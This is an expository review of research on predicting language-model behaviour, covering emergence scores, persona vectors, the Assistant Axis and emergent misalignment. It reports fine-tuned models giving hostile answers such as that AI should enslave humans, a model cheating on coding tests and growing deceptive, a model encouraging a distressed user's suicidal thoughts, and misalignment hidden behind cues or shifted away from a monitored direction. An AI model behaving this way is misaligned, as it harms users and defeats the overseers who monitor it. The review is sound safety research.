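Rajpal and Goodman published a follow-up in November 2026, with the same design but only two of the held-out systems. They varied settings such as how strongly the input drives the units, training networks with 100 combinations of settings in each of 20 repetitions. They then asked how far the learned representation depended on those settings, using the measure

Λ = 1 − I(θ; F(V)) / I(θ; F(X)).

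Here θ stands for the settings, F(V) is how much the representation reveals about the three hidden quantities, and F(X) is a summary of the units' activity. Λ is 1 if the representation retains no information about the settings, and 0 if it retains as much as the units do.

On the training systems, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 and was halfway there by about epoch 8. Psi reached its minimum by about epoch 10 and was halfway through its recovery by about epoch 40, about 32 epochs after Λ's halfway point. The networks became largely independent of their settings well before Psi recovered.

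To test how much of this depended on the task, the researchers trained control networks to predict values that were either shuffled or taken from an unrelated sequence. Λ still rose to about 0.85, so roughly two fifths of the original rise did not depend on a real task. Psi fell as before but did not recover. This is the best evidence in either study that the later rise in Psi reflects learning about how the systems change over time.

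The November experiments provide much weaker evidence of emergence. Psi was negative throughout, even after the researchers corrected for overlap between pairs of units, so it can't establish emergence. Rajpal and Goodman therefore interpret only changes in psi.

On the training systems, networks with real targets gained about 115 nats (166 bits) more Psi than the controls. The macro variable has only three numbers, and for their own predictability to account for 115 nats, each would need a correlation with its next value within about one part in 10³³ of perfect. Nearly all the gain must therefore come from the terms for individual units, which means that each unit came to carry less information about the representation's future. That can happen when information spreads across the network or when the units overlap less, and neither requires a new pattern in the whole.

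The follow-up also weakens the comparison with grokking. Error fell steadily on unfamiliar mixtures and new systems as well as on the training systems, so the networks showed no period of memorising without generalising. In the July paper, Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether generalisation requires emergence, and propose looking for networks that generalise without it.

Rajpal and Goodman looked for the same pattern in recordings from the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex of eight rats that learned, over eight sessions, to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze. For each session, they trained a small network with a bottleneck to predict the animal's position and velocity half a second later. Psi again fell and then rose in both areas. But the prediction error also rose in the last sessions, after Psi had started to rise, whereas the artificial network's error kept falling.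 They accept that linking emergence to generalisation in brains will require experiments designed for the purpose.

### Synergy between attention heads

Language models are much larger than these networks, so researchers have had to measure bigger parts. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, mostly used attention heads, components in each layer that gather information from earlier in the text. The models wrote 100-token answers to prompts for tasks ranging from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. At each token, the researchers recorded the overall size of each head's output as a single number.

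For each pair of attention heads, the researchers measured the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. They averaged the results for each head across its pairs, then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in a DeepSeek model where the parts measured were "experts", modules that the model uses selectively. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

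Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then intervened on the models. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the most redundant heads.

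Finally, they further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics, updating only half of its heads. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half, and much higher accuracy than updating the redundant half. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example solutions, the choice made no significant difference. The researchers explain this contrast by citing earlier findings that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation and supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, because the problems used for reinforcement learning and for testing both came from the MATH dataset. They also used a single model, with five runs of each kind.

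The interventions show that synergistic heads matter more than average for the tasks, but not that synergy is the reason. The synergy ranking largely follows a head's position in the network, so choosing synergistic heads mostly means choosing heads in the middle layers. Those layers might be important for other reasons, and comparing against random heads from the whole network doesn't control for that. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers would be more informative.

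Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also did not analyse the multilayer perceptrons, which contain a large share of a model's parameters. They acknowledge that the size of a head's output is a crude summary. Two outputs of equal size can point in opposite directions, which matters for any activation direction linked to a trait. Riedl and Rosas add that the study measures synergy only between pairs of heads, so it would miss information that three or more heads carry jointly.

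### Groups of ten agents

The parts can also be whole language models. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or see one another's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

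Identical agents do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 45 and all ten agents guess 5. The total is 50, which is too high. If they all go down to 4, the total is 40, which is too low, and they can alternate between the two guesses forever. To reach 45, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The success rates did not differ significantly.

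Persona prompts made agents more consistently different from one another, and the added instruction increased this further. The guesses of three agents together carried significant information about the group's next error only when that instruction was included. But a third agent added almost no information to that from the best pair, so the agents were mainly aligned with one another instead of forming a pattern that required all three.

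The evidence for synergy is mixed. Riedl calculated Psi with the group's error as the macro variable and the agents' guesses as the parts. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a significant score at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce. When Riedl combined all the groups, the result was highly significant. That can happen if many groups score slightly above shuffled data, but Psi then can't reliably show whether a particular group is emergent. After correction for bias, the evidence for a positive Psi was strongest with the plain prompt and weakest with the prompt that asked agents to think about one another.

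Riedl also used a pairwise measure of synergy and redundancy to predict which groups would succeed. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the combination did (p = 0.014), perhaps because a group needs both a shared aim and different roles. The third prompt may have improved performance by increasing synergy, but the evidence for this fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Riedl acknowledges that synergy, redundancy and success develop together, so it is hard to tell what causes what. Four other models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, mostly failed to coordinate. All the experiments used the same game, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary behaviour.

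### No tests on unsafe behaviour

The outcomes in these experiments were forecasting error, accuracy in mathematics and success in a game, which all concern capability or generalisation. A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study using a causal-emergence score to predict unsafe behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. The five conjectures that Riedl and Rosas propose for future research concern sudden generalisation, uneven abilities, step-by-step reasoning, conversations over several turns and reasoning about other minds, but not unsafe behaviour.

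Even if a causal emergence score is linked to a model's capability, it may not predict misbehaviour, because a model may use the same ability to solve a problem honestly or to deceive someone about the answer. To test whether the score is useful for safety, researchers would have to measure it in one set of situations and use it to predict how often the model misbehaves in others. They would also have to compare these predictions with those from a simpler measure, such as the model's past rate of misbehaviour.

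## Personas and internal directions as predictors of language-model behaviour

Safety researchers who want to predict misbehaviour have mostly used the persona a model enacts, a more familiar macro variable than a causal-emergence score. If one persona shapes many of a model's outputs, a change in it should alter the model's behaviour in many situations, including untested ones. But detecting that training has changed a model is easier than forecasting what it will do in a new situation, so a persona measure can succeed at the first and fail at the second. Even a measure that forecasts well may be a poor means of controlling the model.

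### Insecure code and hostile answers

Much of the interest in personas comes from an accidental discovery. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

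Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management scholar quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), notes that the rate reached about 50 per cent in newer models. But these figures describe models altered in a particular way, not the assistants most people use. The altered models may also still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test of only such requests can miss the change.

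Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two controls in the original experiment. One used the same coding requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The educational control is more informative because the assistant's answers were the same as in the main experiment and only their apparent motive differed.

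### Why a change of character would spread

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* that fits both the breadth of the effect and the results of the controls. They propose that a language model first learns to predict text by and about many people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, each training example shifts the Assistant towards the kind of character who would give that answer to that request.

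This could happen within a few examples. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 1 per cent on a malicious programmer and 99 per cent on an honest one. The malicious programmer leaves a security flaw in 80 per cent of programs, and the honest one in 5 per cent. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of malice by 16. After three, the weight on the malicious programmer is 98 per cent, and everything else that such a person might say has become more likely too. But if the user asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it and the weights would not change. Fine-tuning does not actually update odds in this way, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of the analogy too strong for the evidence.

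The same reasoning explains other results. A technique called inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples, and the misalignment then spreads less. Another team trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to act as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

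Other explanations don't need a change of persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found much the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model loses its ability to keep different characters distinct. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep giving the same questionnaire answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would show its character can shift without such a collapse.

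### Distance from the training data

The most direct challenge comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. For each prompt, they recorded the original model's activity before any harmful fine-tuning and compared it with the average activity for the training prompts:

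distance = 1 − cos(prompt activity, average training activity).

The cosine is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Another AI model scored how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so answers tended to be more evil on prompts closer to the training data.

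This is a real forecast, because the distances come from the model before fine-tuning, but it is less precise than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and they reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest. The scoring model's ratings also correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings.

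Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Averaged over four models, the correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. In one of the four models, Olmo, however, the correlation was almost the same with the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The comparison suggests that fine-tuning does not switch a model entirely to one character that behaves the same way everywhere, but it does not rule out a persona that some contexts bring out more than others.

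The form of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average across their tests when the data were in code form. A theory based only on the character behind an answer would not predict so large a difference.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the persona inside the model. They first showed that the effect does not depend on code, since training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also produced broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice did too, and some models trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

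The researchers searched GPT-4o's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activity. They recorded each feature's average level on a set of test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 of 2.1 million features that had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these by adding its direction to the model's activity, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

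The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

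These experiments are good evidence that the features affect behaviour, but they don't show that a single variable explains misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making its answers less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. Models fine-tuned on different data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehaviour.

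The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among the main fine-tuned models. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had picked the feature for rising in many of those same models. A better test was a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment evaluation. The feature had still risen in that model, and other evaluations found that the model had become more deceptive.

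The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the behavioural test still showed 0 per cent misalignment. Misalignment appeared in the model's behaviour once 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad.

### Misalignment behind a cue

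Wang and colleagues reported that the misalignment was easy to undo. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training on a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

Later work suggests that such repairs can hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues asked models the usual questions, then asked them again with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

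| Model and fine-tuning | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | near 0 | near 0 |

In the third row, the educational requests did not fully protect GPT-4.1, which weakens one of the original controls. The second row is more reassuring, because a large amount of harmless training left only a small risk even with the cue.

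These results may also explain the early warning. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on data with only 5 per cent insecure code were already misaligned when the prompt contained a coding cue, so the toxic persona feature may have detected a real change that the standard questions missed. This is a conjecture, because the two teams used different mixtures of data. If it is right, the feature was more sensitive than a poor behavioural test, but a test with the right cue would also have found the problem. The feature would therefore be most useful when nobody knows the right cue.

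Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, similarly propose that a shared default persona influences behaviour everywhere and that local personas add to it in particular contexts. The effects of training should then spread widely if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes a local one. Zhao and Wu fine-tuned 120 models and found that how similar a training context's persona was to the default one helped to predict how narrowly a behaviour generalised, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B. If they are right, a single persona score for a model is too coarse, because the score depends on the context.

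Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid effect largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. This turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones, so it could not serve as a reliable detector. The main experiments used only one model, but they show how easily researchers can mistake the effect of a surface feature of the data for a change in the model's character.

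### How to make a persona vector

A sparse autoencoder produces millions of features that researchers then have to search. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described a more direct method that starts from a named trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The traits they studied included evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and a tendency to hallucinate.

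For evil, the researchers give the model the same questions under two contrasting instructions, one to be evil and one to be kind. They record the activity while the model answers, average it for each group, and subtract:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for the evil answers and (1, 1) for the kind ones. The persona vector is then (2, 0). The second number cancels because it reflects something the two sets of answers share, such as the topic. To score a new answer with activity h, researchers measure how far it points along the vector:

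score = h · v / ‖v‖.

An answer with activity (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. Adding αv to the activity steers the model, strengthening the trait when α is positive and weakening it when α is negative. With α = −0.5, the same activity becomes (1.5, 4) and the score drops to 1.5.

The vector can also screen training data by forecasting how the data will change a model's behaviour before it is trained on them. Researchers use the vector to score the answers in the data and the model's own answers to the same prompts, then take the average difference. If the training answers average 2.5 and the model's own answers average 1.2, the data lie 1.3 units further towards the trait, and training on them should push the model that way.

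However, the same data can have opposite effects on the persona, depending on the fine-tuning method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, moved the models towards the misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning on identical data moved them away from it. According to the paper, adopting the persona is the easiest way to produce insecure code when a model has little capacity to change, while a model with more capacity can learn the code separately. A forecast based only on the data would therefore be wrong for one of the two methods. The reversal occurred when the harm in the data was hidden, whereas openly harmful data produced misalignment with either method.

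Steering also has side effects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows four traits through a model's training, treats steering strength as a trade-off between expressing the trait and writing good text. It calls the vectors a useful summary but not a complete account of the mechanism. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some pairs of traits interfere when researchers steer with both, and that the standard method could not extract a vector for certain traits. In at least one such case, a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked. The paper rejects the popular view that users can adjust traits independently.

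Training a model to score well on a persona vector may also stop the vector from working as a monitor. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's direction, the model came to represent the same trait along other directions. The paper's own method removes a whole set of directions instead of penalising one, and the trait did not return in a second round of training.

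### Whether one direction fits every model

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different data sets share nearly the same misalignment direction. If so, researchers could find the direction once and use it on other fine-tuned versions of a model. Li and colleagues tested this claim with a wider range of data. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

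They also tried removing directions from the Olmo model they had trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. "Remove the misalignment direction" is therefore an ambiguous instruction, like "set total cholesterol to medium", because its effect depends on which version the experimenter removes.

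*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* gives more support to the idea of a shared persona. It found that a persona moved from one Qwen2.5 model to another could still cause misalignment, although it describes the persona as only partly shared. Both results can be true, since a direction may transfer between similar models and still fail when the training data differ in kind. Researchers therefore need to test a direction on each new model before using it there.

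### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single variable that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. They instructed a Gemma, a Qwen and a Llama model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five instructions, and the researchers averaged each model's activity for each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activity in its usual character minus the average across the roles it fully played.

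The axis closely matched the largest source of variation among the roles in all three models, with professional roles such as reviewer at one end and fantastical ones such as bard at the other. A similar pattern of roles appeared in each model, and in Gemma before it was trained as an assistant. This is better evidence of transfer than there is for the misalignment direction, though researchers still have to calculate the axis separately for each model.

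Lu and colleagues tested when models leave their usual character by having other AI models hold long conversations with them. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when a simulated user described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

The next experiment tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers. The researchers gave each model a role and an unrelated question, recorded its position, and then asked it something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They repeated this with 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. Position correlated with the later rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the Assistant end rarely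 gave harmful answers. Further away, position predicted harm poorly. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful. Reading the role instruction would have been enough to distinguish them.

Reading the text may be a strong alternative to measuring the axis in other cases too. Lu and colleagues used a small separate model to convert each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Those numbers alone explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis. A monitor that reads only the conversation could therefore estimate much of what the axis measures. To show that the axis adds information, researchers would have to compare how well the axis and the text predict harmful answers in the same conversations.

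The evidence for control is stronger. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, and steering towards the Assistant end reduced this considerably. Constant steering is a blunt tool, so the researchers also tried activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest allowed score. If τ is 5, the formula leaves a score of 7 unchanged and raises a score of 2 to 5 by adding 3v. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama in this way cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that did best on these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

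Steering away from the Assistant has no such consistent effect. Qwen tended to invent a human life story, Gemma preferred non-human identities, and Llama was evenly split between the two. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma both became mystical and poetic. Steering away from the Assistant is less well defined than steering toward it because it leaves open what the model should become.

### A forecast from behaviour alone

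A persona variable inside the model should at least beat a forecast that uses only the model's past behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, published a strong forecast of that kind in November. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and then measured how often the trait appeared on others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell close to a line:

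Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches out rates near 0 and 100 per cent so that a straight line can fit them. Suppose that for one pair of subjects α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of questions on the trained subject, the forecast for the new subject is 31 per cent. If it gives unsafe answers to 84 per cent, the forecast is 54 per cent.

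Models of different sizes and families followed roughly the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to forecast the fifth, it explained a median of 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy. Exceptions included an Olmo model whose unsafe behaviour spread from extreme sports to medicine much less than in the other models.

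A shared persona would explain why one rate predicts another so well, but the forecast works whether or not such a persona exists. Making the forecast requires fine-tuning the model, measuring its behaviour on the trained subject, and already having a line that relates the rates for that pair of subjects. The forecast could also fail for the mixed data that Dubiński and colleagues used, where models misbehaved after a coding cue and looked normal without one. Distance from the training data can be calculated without fine-tuning a model, but it predicts which prompts will bring out the worst answers rather than how often a model will misbehave.

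Distance could not predict the effect of small changes to a question, a weakness that any coarse measure may share. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, its meaning barely changed, but the evilness of the answers varied widely. The general misalignment direction predicted this variation in some models but not in others, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.69. A direction that the researchers fitted to graded answers from the same fine-tuned model did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. This is the clearest sign in these studies that an internal direction can predict variation that simpler measures cannot. But the researchers had to fit it separately to each fine-tuned model, so it is not a general measure of character.

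Mukherjee and colleagues also found a way to limit the spread of unsafe behaviour that the internal directions had not indicated. Training only the last three layers of a model still taught it the behaviour, but the behaviour spread less than when only the first three were trained. Steering produced the most unsafe answers when applied to the middle layers, so the layers where steering has the most effect are evidently not a reliable guide to which layers to train.

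### What would count against the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or character would be evidence against their model. Some examples seem to qualify, such as language models claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradicting themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and obeying harmful requests after reading a string of near-gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the underlying system, which fails to portray the Assistant accurately, like a novelist who gets a fact wrong.

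That may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a bizarre answer counts as a bad portrayal and a malicious one as a different character, almost any behaviour fits. The theory is easier to refute when it makes a prediction before training. One prediction that an experiment could settle is that an assistant trained to say it doesn't know its confidential instructions will become more willing to lie elsewhere than one trained to say it can't reveal them.

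One result from Dubiński and colleagues seems difficult for the persona account to explain. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, and tried to contain the effect by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. With no instruction at test time, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. When told never to adopt unexpected characters, some of them claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates. An actor who understood the instruction would not respond like that, so the models seem to have reacted partly to familiar words. The effect varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt largely avoided it.

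Even if the theory is right about the Assistant, the Assistant's character may not determine everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the underlying model has alien aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it has no aims and resembles an operating system that runs characters. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. Asked to continue the user's words, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. The version before assistant training usually showed no such preference. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice, which is evidence against the strictest operating-system view, in which the trained model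 still only predicts text. Many of the other views can explain the finding, including a looser operating-system view in which the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, from a character who knows about them to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Switching would deceive users even though neither character was lying, and a persona vector for dishonesty might not detect it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. They did not notice their persona-based account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the later stages of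 training, but they think it could become much less useful in the future.

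## Whether dispositions measured in tests predict behaviour elsewhere

Mukherjee and colleagues' forecasts used only the model's past behaviour, with no information from inside it. A disposition is also a macro variable based on behaviour alone. Researchers put a model in a set of test situations, measure how often it cheats, flatters or deceives, and treat the average as a property of the model. An average over many situations can hide an exception, as the average over seven microstates did. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when measuring people's dispositions.

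### Single acts and averages

*…What God and the Angels Know of us?* describes an influential study of honesty in 8,000 schoolchildren. Children who readily inflated their own test scores did not reliably cheat on a puzzle. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that such inconsistency is normal. The correlation between a trait and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, rarely exceeded 0.3 or 0.4. Psychologists call the resulting dispute the person–situation debate.

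Defenders of traits replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person. An honest child may cheat once because a neighbour whispers the answer. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that measures of behaviour become more reliable as researchers average more occasions, a result that *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* describes as holding across several kinds of response. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement:

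rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between two single observations, and rₖ is the correlation between two averages of k observations each. If r is 0.2, rₖ is 0.56 for averages of five observations and 0.83 for averages of twenty. An r of 0.2 means that stable differences between people account for a fifth of the variance and noise accounts for the rest. Averaging twenty observations divides the noise variance by twenty, from 0.8 to 0.04, so stable differences account for 0.2/0.24, or 0.83, of the variance in the averages.

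The same numbers show that both sides were partly right. An average of twenty acts correlates at 0.83 with another average of twenty, but at only √(0.2 × 0.83) = 0.41 with one further act. A correlation of 0.4 with a single act is therefore compatible with a real and well-measured trait, but it is still a weak basis for predicting that act.

### Why a reliable measure can be a poor predictor

Averaging test scores makes them more reliable, meaning that a repeat of the test would give a similar result. It doesn't guarantee that they are valid measures of behaviour elsewhere, because people differ in how they respond to particular situations. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* gives the example of one person who is agreeable in a quarrel but not in a game, and another who is the reverse. In one group of Dutch students, such individual patterns accounted for about 20 per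 cent of the variance in each of five major traits. General differences between people accounted for another 20 per cent, and differences between situations for about 12 per cent.

Suppose the remaining 48 per cent is noise. The 12 per cent moves everyone up or down together, so it doesn't affect how people compare. We can then calculate how well three ways of testing people would work:

| What the researcher records | Correlation with a repeat of the same test | Correlation with a person's typical behaviour in a new situation |
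|---|---|---|
| One act | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Twenty acts in one situation | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| One act in each of twenty situations | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Observing twenty acts in one situation gives the most reliable score, but observing one act in each of twenty situations predicts behaviour in a new situation better. Even unlimited testing across unlimited situations would raise the last figure only to 0.71, because a general average doesn't include a person's specific response to the new situation. The calculation also assumes that the new situation resembles the tested ones as much as they resemble one another.

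*Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* explains that in a "strong" situation, norms lead nearly everyone to act alike, so differences between people don't show. Very easy and very hard exam questions also fail to show differences between students. Similarly, a safety test in which no model misbehaves can't distinguish a trustworthy model from one that would misbehave if given a slightly stronger incentive.

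Most personality psychologists now accept that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* describes two current theories. One treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states instead of a fixed level, and the other treats personality as a system for turning situations into behaviour. On either view, a forecaster should record how a person's behaviour varies as well as its average. Dubiński and colleagues found that language models can have personas that appear only after certain cues, which is a reason to record both for AI too.

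### Personality questionnaires for models

The easiest way to measure a disposition is to ask about it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models two standard questionnaires, one on the five major personality traits and one on self-regulation. Models trained to follow instructions gave more stable answers than models without that training, with about 40 per cent less variability on the five traits. Their self-reported traits also correlated much as human traits do. For example, models that scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on self-regulation.

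The researchers then tested behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models. In a card game, a model chose how many cards to turn over, with the risk of a penalty growing with each card. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it a user's opposing opinion and checked whether it changed its answer.

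Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent ran in the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. So although the questionnaires were fairly reliable, they had little validity. One model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance, with 82 per cent of its links matching the direction found in humans.

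A questionnaire can help predict behaviour even if its links to behaviour run in the opposite direction from those in humans, as long as they are consistent. For example, it would still be useful if models that called themselves agreeable were consistently less sycophantic. But the links varied between models and tasks, so a forecaster would have to work them out for each combination. The results for individual models come from repeated runs of the same model, and stable answers leave little variation to compare with behaviour, so the study is weaker evidence about differences between models. It also excluded models trained to reason at length before answering.

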